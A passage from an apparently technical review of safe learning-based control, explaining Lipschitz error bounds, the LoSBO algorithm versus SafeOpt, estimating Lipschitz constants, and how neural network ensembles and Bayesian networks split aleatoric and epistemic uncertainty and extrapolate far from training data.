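If L = 3 and E = 0.1, and the readings are 1.0 at x = 0 and 0.4 at x = 0.4, then at x = 0.2 the first cone limits f to between 0.3 and 1.7, and the second limits it to between −0.3 and 1.1. Together they put f between 0.3 and 1.1, so an estimate of 0.7, the middle of that range, is off by at most 0.4.

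If L and E are valid, the bounds hold with certainty at all inputs and times, so there is no failure probability δ. They hold however the controller chose the inputs, even if the noise is biased or correlated.

Fiedler and colleagues trace the method in control engineering to a 2004 paper by Milanese and Novara, though similar methods existed earlier. In a 2014 thesis, Calliess extended it to functions satisfying the weaker condition |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖^α with α below 1, and control engineers call his version *kinky inference*. *On the Theory of Lipschitz Continuous Machine Learning* (Huang, 2023) restates Milanese and Novara's main result. Given only the data, L and E, no method can give tighter bounds than u and l, and no prediction has a smaller worst-case error than their midpoint.

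Repeated measurements can tighten the bounds quickly. If 100 readings at one input have noise spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, the largest and smallest noise values come close to those limits, and the bounds typically determine f to within about 0.002, compared with 0.06 for the GP bound. This works only if the noise comes close to its assumed limits. If the true noise never exceeds 0.05 and the engineer assumes E = 0.1, an uncertainty of at least 0.05 remains however many readings are taken. A single glitch larger than E can also make a bound permanently false, because the formulas keep the most extreme readings. Sometimes the lower bound then ends up above the upper one, which shows that L or E is wrong.

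### Taking the Gaussian process out of the safety check

Fiedler and colleagues use the lower bound in their algorithm LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization). It is SafeOpt with a different safety check. If h is the lowest safe score and the algorithm has read the score y_t at a setting x_t, it adds to the safe set every setting x with

y_t − E − L‖x − x_t‖ ≥ h.

With y_t = 1.0, E = 0.1, L = 3 and h = 0, every setting within 0.3 of x_t is safe.

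The Lipschitz condition gives f(x) ≥ f(x_t) − L‖x − x_t‖, and the noise limit gives f(x_t) ≥ y_t − E. Together they give f(x) ≥ y_t − E − L‖x − x_t‖ ≥ h. The algorithm starts from settings known to be safe and tries only settings in the safe set, so by induction it never tries an unsafe one, and this guarantee is deterministic.

LoSBO still fits a GP, but only to decide which safe setting to try next. A wrong kernel or β can slow the search but can't make it unsafe, so engineers may tune β freely, even during a run.

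Fiedler and colleagues compared LoSBO with SafeOpt on 100 random one-dimensional functions with a norm of 10, running each algorithm 10,000 times per function. The table's last column gives the score of the best setting found, as a percentage of the distance from the safety threshold to the function's maximum.

| Algorithm | Runs that never got started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
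|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 20 | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

The 2,862 unsafe runs with β = 2, described earlier, therefore came from the worst of the 100 functions. With the correct norm, SafeOpt was safe, but nearly a third of its runs never began exploring. LoSBO could explore with the optimistic β = 2 without risk, which probably explains its better final performance.

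In another test, the GP's length scale was four times too long, and SafeOpt with the theoretical β made unsafe trials in 12.57% of runs. (Fiedler and colleagues give 9.43% for the worst function in this test. The worst function's rate can't be lower than the average, so one of the figures must be wrong.) LoSBO's safety doesn't depend on the length scale.

The comparison favoured LoSBO in one respect, because Fiedler and colleagues found L by evaluating each function on a fine grid and adding 10%, which nobody can do with a real machine. SafeOpt used the same L, but LoSBO's safety depends on it more heavily.

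LoSBO also isn't guaranteed to explore enough. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it doesn't in some pathological cases, although they saw none. Its steps shrink near the threshold, so in the example above, the next step after a reading of 0.25 can be at most 0.05. Fiedler and colleagues recommend making E twice the noise limit, because otherwise a safe setting just above the threshold can produce a reading below it and trigger a needless emergency stop.

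### Bounding a neural network's error between data points

The same reasoning can bound the error of a neural dynamics model. Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, train a network g to predict the next state, and assume deterministic dynamics and exact measurements. The error f − g is then known at each training point. If the error has Lipschitz constant L, every point x in the region covered by the data satisfies

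‖f(x) − g(x)‖ ≤ Lb + e,

where b is the largest distance from any point in the region to the nearest training point, and e is the largest error at a training point. In their one-dimensional example, L = 0.1919, b = 0.3633 and e = 0.1161, so the network is off by at most 0.186 anywhere in the region.

Here L limits how fast the model's error changes, not how fast the dynamics change. If the network has captured most of the variation in the dynamics, the remaining error may change slowly. Knuth and colleagues estimated L at only about 0.09 to 0.21 in their experiments. A GP with a physics model as its prior benefits in the same way.

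Their planner stays close to the training data, where the bound holds. At each step, the controller computes the action that the network predicts will take the system exactly to the next planned state. The true next state is then within the error bound of the planned one, and the next action corrects for the difference. Deviations therefore don't build up as they do in Koller and colleagues' ellipsoids. This method requires at least as many controls as state coordinates, so it doesn't work for the car, which has two coordinates and one brake.

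Knuth and colleagues tested the planner in simulation. For a quadrotor with six state coordinates, the error bound was 0.134. The quadrotor never collided over 500 plans around obstacles, and in a test without obstacles it strayed from its plans by at most about 0.01. For a robot arm with seven joints, the largest deviation over 20 plans was 0.107, close to the bound of 0.111. When a planner used the same network but ignored the bound, the quadrotor strayed from its plans by 10.6 on average.

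The guarantee is probabilistic because Knuth and colleagues have to estimate L. They draw many random pairs of points, record the steepest slope among them, and repeat this many times. They then fit a distribution with an upper limit to the recorded slopes and set L to that limit plus a margin, so that the estimate is high enough with probability 0.975. The method needs three such constants, one for the error and two for parts of the network, so the overall probability is 0.975³, or about 93%. The guarantee holds for all time, unlike the guarantees per episode or per trajectory in some other work.

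That figure is valid only in the limit of infinitely many pairs per sample. Knuth and colleagues accept the fitted distribution unless a statistical test rejects it, but a distribution that passes may still be wrong. In one arm experiment, they estimated the constant from 275 points. The input has 14 coordinates, seven joint angles and seven controls, so a grid of 275 points would have only about 1.5 points along each axis. A sample this thin could easily miss a small region where the error changes steeply.

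### Where the constant comes from

In their 2025 abstract, Fiedler and colleagues suggest deriving L from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation, and say that practitioners must judge case by case whether this works. They are applying their approach to a car's tracking controller.

For some systems, no finite Lipschitz constant L exists. Suppose a ball rolls towards a wall at 2 m/s and bounces back at 1.6 m/s. If it would reach the wall just after the current time step ends, its next velocity is 2 m/s towards the wall. If it starts slightly closer, its next velocity is 1.6 m/s away from the wall. This discontinuity violates any Lipschitz condition, and also the weaker condition in kinky inference. If the wall deforms slightly and the bounce takes a millisecond, L is finite but at least 1,800, because a 2-millimetre shift in the starting position changes the next velocity by 3.6 m/s.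 With L that large, the next velocity one centimetre from a measured state could differ from the measured value by 18 m/s. Robots that grasp, walk or push make such contacts constantly. Knuth and colleagues' arm had to avoid the table, so their experiment didn't test contact.

The steepest slope between two measured points is easy to compute, but it gives only a lower limit on L because the function may be steeper somewhere else. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) argues that noisy data can't give an upper bound on L either, unless the samples cover every input. The paper constructs a lower confidence bound that converges to the true constant. This bound can serve as an upper bound only in the sense that lowering the confidence level makes it exceed the true constant more often.

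Noise can also make the estimate far too high. Two readings taken at inputs 0.01 apart, each off by 0.1 in opposite directions, give a slope of 20 even if the function is flat. Calliess and others therefore, in effect, subtract the part of each difference that bounded noise could explain. The result is again a lower limit.

A further problem for safe learning, which Fiedler and colleagues stress, is that the settings tried in order to estimate L must already be safe. The safe settings may also be the least informative ones. In the earlier example, a setting a multiplies the state at each step, so a state of 1 becomes a¹⁰⁰ after 100 steps. Suppose the system is safe if this final state is at most 1. The slope of a¹⁰⁰ never exceeds 0.003 for settings from 0 to 0.9, but it is 100 at the edge of safety, a = 1. An algorithm that used L = 0.003 would certify as safe every setting within 300 of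 0.9, including a = 2, where the state grows to about 10³⁰.

Other work studies how many samples are enough when any input is safe to try. *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) estimates the Lipschitz constant from random evaluations, in effect rounding the steepest observed slope up to the next value on a fixed scale. The estimate becomes valid after finitely many evaluations, but how many depends on the unknown function.

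Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023), in *On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation*, prove how fast the number of samples has to grow. Huang's thesis gives the formula for noise-free measurements. Suppose each of d input coordinates ranges over an interval of length M, and no second derivative of the function exceeds K. Any method that estimates L to within ε for all such functions then needs at least

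n ≥ (MK / 20ε)ᵈ

samples. With M = 1, K = 10 and ε = 0.1, this is 5ᵈ, which is 625 samples for four coordinates and about 10¹⁶ for 23. Huang and colleagues also give an algorithm whose sample requirement grows at the optimal rate, so the exponential growth is a property of the problem, not of the method. The number of samples depends on K, so to know when they have enough, engineers must replace the unknown limit on the slope with a limit on the curvature. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) studies how many random samples suffice in the worst case to approach the true constant from below. According to its formula, halving the tolerance multiplies the number of samples by about 128 for four coordinates and by about 10¹³ for 23.

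### The data cost of a weak assumption

Even if L is known, a Lipschitz bound needs many more measurements than a kernel bound when the function is smooth. For example, a function with norm 2 under a squared exponential kernel with length scale 1 has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2. Halfway between two noise-free measurements 0.2 apart, the Lipschitz bound allows an error of 0.2, while the kernel bound allows only 0.014. If the measurements are ten times closer together, the Lipschitz bound shrinks by a factor of ten and the kernel bound by a factor of a hundred. The kernel bound is tighter because it uses the function's curvature as well as its slope, but it holds only if the function is that smooth.

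The number of measurements needed grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. To guarantee an error of at most 0.3 with L = 3, even without noise, every input has to be within 0.1 of a measurement. For four coordinates that each range over an interval of length 1, a grid with 10 points per coordinate achieves this with 10⁴ measurements. A car taking two measurements per second could collect that many in under an hour and a half.

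HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot often used to compare learning algorithms, has 17 state coordinates and 6 controls. The same grid would have 10²³ points, which is still too few, because the centres of the grid cells are 0.24 from the nearest point and the error bound there is 0.72. Keeping every input within 0.1 of a measurement takes at least about 10²⁵ points, however they are arranged.

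Bounding the Lipschitz constant of a neural network's error, instead of that of the dynamics, can avoid this only if the engineer knows that the bound holds everywhere. Estimating the constant from data also takes exponentially many samples. If the constant is known to be 0.1 and the network fits its training data perfectly, each input needs only a measurement within a distance of 3, so a single point at the centre would cover all 23 coordinates.

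A safety proof doesn't need the same accuracy everywhere, though. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021) study how many evaluations an algorithm needs to find the maximum of a Lipschitz function and certify that it is within ε of the true one. That number is nearly proportional to the integral of 1/(max f − f(x) + ε)ᵈ over all inputs, so regions far below the maximum need few evaluations. Similarly, with L = 3 and no noise, a setting that scores 3 above the safety threshold certifies everything within a distance of 1, while one that scores 0.3 above it certifies only a distance of 0.1. Most of the measurements are therefore needed near the boundary of the safe set. For a system with 23 coordinates, however, that boundary has 22 dimensions, so needing fewer measurements elsewhere does little to make the total practical.

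## Can a neural network tell missing knowledge from randomness?

A Lipschitz bound needs far too many measurements for a system with 23 coordinates, and a GP becomes slow when the data set is large, so engineers usually model such systems with neural networks. As Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues write in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026), ordinary networks tend to overfit the small data sets available early in learning, so researchers prefer networks that also output an uncertainty. Many of these networks output separate numbers for aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

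A controller needs separate estimates of missing knowledge and randomness because they call for different responses. Suppose the model predicts that full braking slows the car by 4 m/s in the next half second, give or take 0.5 m/s. If the 0.5 comes from gusts and uneven grip, the controller needs a margin for it on every future drive. If it comes from a lack of wet-road stops in the training data, the controller should avoid hard stops in the wet for now, and a few gentle tests will let it drop most of the margin. An exploring controller will keep returning to a windy stretch of road where it has nothing left to learn if the model labels gusts as missing knowledge. If the model instead labels missing knowledge as randomness, the controller never runs the wet-road tests and keeps the wide margin.

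*Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that responds to epistemic uncertainty with caution. It trains several networks and stops a rollout as soon as the predictions of any two differ by more than a threshold. Without this rule, the method performed worse on a simulated robot arm than the policy it started from.

### Several networks that may disagree

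The most common design is the *probabilistic ensemble*, which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell introduced in 2017 and Chua and colleagues applied to learned dynamics in 2018. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) describes the method. Each of E networks takes a state and an action and outputs a normal distribution for the next state, with mean μ and variance σ². Each network trains on its own *bootstrapped* data set, a sample of the same size as the original, drawn from it at random with replacement.

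Training minimises the negative log-likelihood, which for a measured value y is, apart from a constant,

(y − μ)² / 2σ² + ½ ln σ².

The first term penalises errors that are large relative to the predicted variance, and the second penalises a large variance. If the squared error averages 0.04, the average loss is −0.30 for σ² = 0.01, −1.11 for σ² = 0.04 and −0.79 for σ² = 0.16. The loss is lowest when σ² equals the average squared error, so the network learns to output that value. If its predicted mean is correct, this value is the variance of the noise.

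The networks start from different random weights and are trained on different bootstrapped sets of the data. Training pushes them towards the same prediction where measurements are plentiful, but not where they are scarce. If the original data contain a single wet stop, each bootstrapped set has about a 63% chance of including it, so in an ensemble of five, about two networks on average are trained without it.

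The variance of a prediction picked at random from the ensemble splits exactly into two parts:

total variance = average of the σ² + variance of the μ.

Researchers treat the average of the networks' predicted variances as aleatoric uncertainty and the variance of their predicted means as epistemic uncertainty. Suppose two networks predict that gentle braking removes 1.0 and 1.4 m/s in half a second, each with a variance of 0.04. The aleatoric part is then 0.04. Each mean is 0.2 from their midpoint of 1.2, so the epistemic part is also 0.04, and the total variance is 0.08.

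The split is a mathematical identity, but the labels are an interpretation, and the second label is unreliable for small ensembles. Vignola and colleagues used five networks on their race car. If five networks were independent draws from a normal distribution, their spread would be less than half the true spread about 13% of the time. A planner comparing 1,000 actions would then underestimate the spread this badly for about 130 of them, and the winner's curse could lead it to choose one of those.

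### The gain

To make a rollout, a computer must choose a network at each step. *Trajectory sampling*, from Chua and colleagues, picks one at random each time and draws the next state from that network's distribution. Suppose the two networks above predict losses of 1.0 and 1.4 m/s per step at every speed, and the car brakes for 16 steps. If the noise really has a variance of 0.04, the total loss of speed varies between real stops with a standard deviation of 0.8 m/s. Trajectory sampling gives 1.13 m/s because it adds the networks' disagreement as if it were fresh noise at each step. It also understates the epistemic uncertainty about the total because it treats errors at successive steps as independent, as do the fresh GP draws in Vignola and colleagues' main experiments.

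Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025), in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two parts before making the rollout. Their method, Infoprop, treats each network as a noisy sensor that observes the same true dynamics, and combines the outputs with a formula from sensor fusion. For one state coordinate, the estimates are

aleatoric variance A = 1 / average of (1/σ²)

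combined mean m = A × average of (μ/σ²)

epistemic variance B = average of (μ − m)²

gain K = A / (A + B).

The gain is the aleatoric share of the total variance. It is near 1 when the networks agree and near 0 when their disagreement is much larger than the noise. In the two-network example, A = 0.04, m = 1.2, B = 0.04 and K = 0.5.

Dividing by σ² gives more weight to networks that output smaller variances. If the first network's variance is 0.01 instead of 0.04, the combined mean moves to 1.08, A falls to 0.016, B rises to 0.054, and the gain is 0.23. A plain average of the variances would give A = 0.025. This weighting is safe only if no network understates the noise. If one network outputs a variance of 0.0001 and the other 0.04, A is 0.0002, whatever the real noise is.

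Infoprop then draws a value from the ensemble and multiplies its distance from the combined mean by a factor K. With K = 0.5, a drawn value of 1.6 becomes 1.4, and a variance of (1 − K)A = 0.02 remains around it. Over many draws, the corrected values have a variance of 0.04, which is only the aleatoric part. The variance of 0.02 around each corrected value measures how much the disagreement has blurred the prediction. Infoprop stops the rollout when this blur is too large in one step or adds up to too much over several.

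Frauenknecht and colleagues tested Infoprop on simulated robots. On a one-legged hopper, its rollouts stayed close to the real data for up to 100 steps, while an earlier method's rollouts had spread widely after 11 steps. On most tasks, the learning agent matched or beat the best earlier method of its type, but on a simulated humanoid, learning became unstable. The 2026 overview reports a hardware test in which a small one-wheeled robot learned to race from 11 minutes of real driving and beat a conventional predictive controller. These results show that Infoprop produces useful training data, but they don't measure how often the real state falls outside the predicted range, which a safety proof needs.

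The method assumes that the networks do not understate the noise and that the ensemble's mean has no systematic error. Frauenknecht and colleagues make these assumptions only in a region where the model is accurate enough, but they find that region by looking for low epistemic uncertainty, so the reasoning is partly circular. If both networks predict 1.4 and the true value is 1.0, then B = 0, the gain is 1, and the point counts as accurate, although the prediction is off by two standard deviations of the noise at every step. The gain measures agreement, and networks that share their data and design can agree on a wrong value. This matters because Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, let a safety filter use the model only where the gain is high.

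### A probability distribution over the weights

Disagreement between five networks has no obvious statistical meaning. *Bayesian neural networks* supply one. The user chooses a prior distribution p(w) over the weights w, and after seeing the data D, Bayes' rule gives the *posterior* distribution

p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) p(w).

The prediction is an average over all possible weights, in proportion to their posterior probability. The variance splits as it does for an ensemble, but if the prior is right and the network can represent the dynamics, the epistemic part is exactly the uncertainty about the mean that remains given the data. As with a Bayesian GP, this does not guarantee anything about a particular car.

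Nobody can compute this average exactly for a network with millions of weights. Different approximations discard different information, and a model with only two weights can illustrate one such loss. Suppose the drop in speed is w₁a + w₂b, where a and b are the pressures in the front and rear brakes, and the two pressures were equal in every test. The data then determine the sum w₁ + w₂ but give no information about the difference. If each weight has a standard normal prior and the data reduce the standard deviation of the sum to 0.01, the posterior standard deviation of the drop in speed is 0.71 for a stop with the front brake alone (a = 1, b = 0).

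*Variational inference* searches a simple family of distributions for the one closest to the posterior. In the usual family, the weights are independent normal variables. In the example, the best fit gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.01, because wider independent distributions would make the sum vary more than the data allow. The stated uncertainty for the front brake alone is therefore 0.01 instead of 0.71.

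The *Laplace approximation* fits a normal distribution around the weights of one trained network, whose width depends on how sharply the fit worsens as the weights change. If it keeps the correlations between weights, it gets the two-weight example right. But the posterior of a real network has many separate peaks, and the approximation covers only one of them.

*Dropout* switches off a random share of the network's units on each pass and uses the spread of predictions over repeated passes as the epistemic uncertainty. If the engineer sets the share at 10% for both 100 measurements and 100,000, nothing in the procedure forces the spread to shrink with more data.

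Finally, a computer can draw samples from the posterior. *Looking at the posterior* (2022) ranks *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* as the most accurate approach, but uses ensembles in its experiments. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo simulates a particle sliding over the landscape of posterior probabilities, and its samples approach the true posterior if it runs long enough. But it takes a great deal of computation. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues ran it for an image classifier on 512 specialised processors, which took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the training data. They wanted a reference for judging faster methods and don't recommend it for practical use.

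| Method | Accuracy, normal images | Accuracy, corrupted images | Same label as the sampled posterior, normal images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.64% | 70.91% | 94.01% (one run against two others) |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 88.49% | 76.99% | 91.52% |
| Variational inference | 86.45% | 75.40% | 88.75% |
| One ordinary network | 83.44% | 71.04% | 85.48% |

The ensemble came closer to the sampled posterior than variational inference did, although it has no explicit Bayesian derivation. However, it had 50 networks, ten times as many as the ensembles used on the race car.

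The second column is surprising because Bayesian methods are popular for situations that differ from the training data, yet the most faithful one was the least accurate on images with blur, noise and similar damage. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) traced the failure to inputs that never vary independently in the training data. In a standard set of handwritten digits, for example, the corner pixels are always black. A black pixel has the value zero, so its weights never affect the fit, and their posterior is the same as their prior. When a damaged image has bright corners, each sampled network therefore adds its own random contribution. Ordinary training penalises large weights, which shrinks the unused ones to zero, so the network ignores the corners. On heavily pixelated photographs, the sampled networks reached 44% accuracy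 and one ordinary network reached 69%. New priors that keep the unused weights small improved the results.

The same behaviour could help a controller. Suppose one input is a wheel-slip sensor that read zero in every dry test. On the first wet stop, the sampled networks would give very different predictions, so the epistemic variance would rise and the controller would slow down. The members of an ordinary ensemble would all ignore the sensor and might agree on a dry-road prediction. The new priors would remove the warning along with the inaccuracy. The image experiments weakly support this. The sampled posterior scored 0.857 and 0.881 at telling familiar images from those of two other data sets, and the ensemble scored 0.853 on both, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

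### Tests of the split

Researchers have tested the split mostly on image classification, where the model outputs a probability for each class. The usual formulas use *entropy*, which measures how spread out a probability distribution is. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the average prediction. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the individual predictions, and the epistemic part is the difference.

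Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) object to these formulas in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. If a model has no information about whether the wheels will lock, so that every probability of locking between 0 and 1 is equally plausible, all the uncertainty should be epistemic. But the formulas classify 0.72 bits as aleatoric and only 0.28 as epistemic. The epistemic part is largest, at 1 bit, when half of the networks are certain that the wheels will lock and half are certain that they won't. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that the epistemic formula measures conflict between predictions more than ignorance.

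They also tested ensembles of ten networks and ten samples from a Laplace approximation on images of digits and everyday objects, increasing the training data from 1% to 100% of what was available. The randomness in the images stayed the same, so the aleatoric estimate should have approached a constant from below. In three of the four combinations of dataset and method, it started high and fell. When they tested models trained on rectangles with irregular polygons, the Laplace approximation put almost all the extra uncertainty in the epistemic part, while the ensemble raised both parts.

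A dynamics model's predicted noise can similarly include the model's own error. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 and a network's mean is wrong by 0.3 across some region, the variance that minimises the training loss there is 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13. More than two thirds of that variance comes from the network's error. With few data, the learned variance can instead be too small, because a flexible network can pass exactly through every training point, which drives the variance towards zero.

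Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, ran a larger test, with 19 methods on 13 tasks. For the 12 methods that allow the entropy split, they ranked the images in a large photograph collection by aleatoric estimate and again by epistemic estimate. The correlation between the two rankings was between 0.78 and 0.99 for every method, so an image with a high aleatoric estimate usually had a high epistemic one. Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are rarer in the training data, which raises the model's epistemic uncertainty about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this unavoidable correlation is no more than 0.45.

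They then looked for separate estimators for the two kinds of uncertainty. They compared aleatoric estimates with how much human labellers disagreed, and checked whether epistemic estimates were higher on corrupted images. One method, which measures how far an image's internal representation lies from those of the training images, was best at spotting corruption, and its estimates were unrelated to the labellers' disagreement. Their correlation with an ordinary network's uncertainty was only 0.15. But this method had used corrupted images of the same severity in training, and its advantage disappeared at the next level of severity.

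These results don't carry over directly to dynamics models. A classifier's probabilities determine both estimates, whereas a network that predicts speed outputs its mean and variance separately, so the two estimates can differ more. There is also less evidence for dynamics models. Frauenknecht and colleagues compared Infoprop's rollouts with the true process in a small example and found slightly too much randomness and no substantial bias, as their assumptions require. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which concerns networks that estimate future reward, finds no explicit proof or experiment showing that ensemble uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate. *Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization* (2024) lists several uncertainty formulas for ensembles of dynamics models, some of which mix the two kinds of uncertainty,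 and cites an earlier comparison in which no formula was best in every environment.

### Networks that are too simple

An ensemble can also make a large error that neither its aleatoric nor its epistemic estimate reveals. Suppose the data contain 10,000 stops, 1% of them on a short icy stretch, and the car decelerates at 8 m/s² on dry road and 1 m/s² on ice. Suppose the networks are too simple to represent the sudden drop and, in the extreme case, can output only one mean and one variance for the whole road. Each network then learns a mean of about 7.93 m/s² and a variance of about 0.49, which is a standard deviation of 0.70 m/s². The bootstrapped data sets differ little, so the networks' means have a standard deviation of only about 0.007 m/s². On the ice, the prediction is wrong by 6.93 m/s², about ten times the aleatoric standard deviation and 1,000 times the epistemic one. The gain is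 above 0.999. More data with the same share of icy stops would make the networks agree more closely without reducing the error.

Wimmer and colleagues count an overly simple model as another source of epistemic uncertainty, but note that it is hard to treat formally and that researchers often leave it out. In both of their 2026 papers, Frauenknecht and colleagues say that epistemic uncertainty indicates the model's error "assuming sufficient model capacity". In one of Wimmer and colleagues' experiments, an ensemble's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty fell considerably when each network was made larger. Some of the apparent randomness may therefore have come from the smaller networks' inability to fit the data, although larger networks can also understate noise by memorising it.

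Engineers can run the same comparison on a dynamics model, enlarging the networks until the aleatoric estimate stops changing. This reveals a misfit only where the data contain enough examples to affect the training loss. In the icy-road example, an ordinary test on held-out stops would not reveal the misfit, because the model's 95% interval, about 6.6 to 9.3 m/s², contains the decelerations of 99% of those stops.

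## Does a neural network's uncertainty grow far from its training data?

An ensemble's members can agree on a wrong answer even where they have data, as on the icy road. A planner can do more damage far from the data, because no measurements constrain the model's predictions there. A GP's standard deviation rises in these regions by construction, but a neural network's may not, and even when it rises, it can remain a small fraction of the error.

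### Confidence along a ray

Most of the theory concerns networks built from the *ReLU*, a function that outputs z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a ReLU classifier becomes arbitrarily confident as its input moves away from the origin in almost any direction.

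A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions with flat boundaries, and on each region it computes a linear function plus a constant. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one can't come back to it. Since there are finitely many, every ray eventually enters a last region and stays there. From then on, the score of class k at the input αx is

f_k(αx) = α⟨v_k, x⟩ + a_k,

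where v_k and a_k are fixed. The class with the steepest line pulls ahead, and its lead grows in proportion to α. The classifier turns scores into probabilities by dividing exp(f_k) by the sum of the exponentials for all classes, so the leader's probability tends to 1. The theorem only requires that no two classes have the same v_k in any region.

Suppose a network trained only on stops from 10 m/s or less predicts whether a car's wheels will lock. If its score for locking exceeds its score for not locking by 1 at 10 m/s, and the gap grows by 0.3 for each additional m/s, the predicted probability of locking rises from 73% at 10 m/s to 99.9% at 30 m/s, where the network has no training data.

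Classifiers are commonly calibrated by dividing all the scores by a constant, but this doesn't help because the top score's lead still grows without limit. Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise images by a growing factor until the classifier reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was between 1.5 and 28 for four image collections. The theorem requires unbounded inputs, but real pixels have a maximum, so they also clipped the multiplied images to the valid range. At least 98.7% of the clipped images still received a confidence above 95%. Training the classifiers to be unsure about noise raised the median factor from 8.1 to 45.3 on one collection of photographs but left it at 9.9 on another.

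### Straight lines in a dynamics model

The argument about rays also applies to dynamics models, which predict numbers instead of classes, so a ReLU network's predicted mean becomes a straight line along each ray. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that this happens almost immediately outside the training data, where straight lines fitted to the networks' predictions explained more than 99% of the variation.

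Suppose a car loses 2·tanh(x) m/s in half a second when the pressure on the brake pedal is x. Because tanh levels off at 1, the loss levels off at 2 m/s, as it would when the tyres reach the limit of their grip. Suppose also that all the training data lie near x = 0, where the curve looks like the line 2x, and that two ensemble members extrapolate as 2.0x and 2.1x.

| Pressure x | True loss of speed | Mean prediction | Standard deviation | Error | Error ÷ standard deviation |
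|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.52 | 2.05 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 11 |
| 2 | 1.93 | 4.10 | 0.10 | 2.17 | 22 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 20.5 | 0.5 | 18.5 | 37 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 205 | 5 | 203 | 41 |

At x = 10 the members predict 20 and 21 m/s, while the true value is about 2 m/s. Their disagreement grows with distance from the training data, but only in proportion to the difference between their slopes, whereas their error grows with the slope itself. A planner looking for the shortest stop would choose the highest available pressure, where the error is largest and makes the stop look shorter than it would be.

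In this example, multiplying the standard deviation by β = 41 would give a valid bound at large x. But if the slopes had been 2.00 and 2.01, β would have to be about 400, and the data near zero don't show which case applies. Stopping a rollout when the networks disagree is also unreliable. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s, Infoprop's gain at x = 2 is 0.8, which looks acceptable, although the prediction is wrong by eleven standard deviations of the noise.

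Xu and colleagues also prove that, for infinitely wide two-layer networks, the slope far along a ray depends on the training data and the ray's direction. Such networks would extrapolate with the same slope if trained on the same data, so members of an ensemble would differ in slope only if bootstrapping gave them different data. Real networks are finite and vary more, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that variation to match the error.

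Linear extrapolation is harmless if the true function is linear and the training data cover every direction. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the networks extrapolated linear functions well when the data covered every direction and much worse when one input had been constant in training. A car's load would be such an input if the car always carried the same load during its tests.

Other activation functions behave differently. Networks with tanh activations extrapolated a tanh function well if the training range was wide enough, but not other functions. Engineers would therefore have to know the shape of the dynamics in advance to choose the right activation. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports a measurement in which a GELU network diverged in both directions, even though the GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, is flat on one side and rises on the other.

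The 2026 overview by Frauenknecht and colleagues compares ensemble disagreement with a dynamics model's true error in a small example. Both are low near the training data and high further away. This supports using disagreement to decide where to stop a rollout, if the ensemble members extrapolate differently enough. A safety proof also requires a bound on the ratio of error to disagreement, which the comparison doesn't establish.

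### A Gaussian process returns to its prior

A GP with a *stationary* kernel, one that depends only on the distance between two inputs, returns to its prior far from the data instead of extrapolating a trend. In the braking example, with a prior mean of 0, a prior standard deviation of 1 and a length scale of 1, the GP would predict about 0 ± 1 at x = 10, an error of two standard deviations.

The GP does better here because its standard deviation no longer depends on a slope fitted near zero. But the engineer chose the prior value, so if the true loss at x = 10 were 50, the GP's standard deviation there would still be 1. Only the norm bound B rules out such a loss.

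### A probability distribution on the last layer

One remedy keeps the trained network and makes only its last layer Bayesian. The outputs of the layer before it are the network's *features*, φ(x), and the last layer multiplies them by weights and adds up the results. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, give these weights a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, usually from a Laplace approximation. For two classes, the confidence is then approximately 1/(1 + exp(−|z|)), with

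z = μᵀφ / √(1 + (π/8) φᵀΣφ).

Far along a ray, the features grow in proportion to the distance. The numerator and denominator of z therefore grow at the same rate, so z approaches a constant and the confidence levels off below 1.

How far the limit falls below 100% depends on Σ. For a single feature whose weight has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, the limit is 96%. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it is 99.99999%, which gives no protection in practice.

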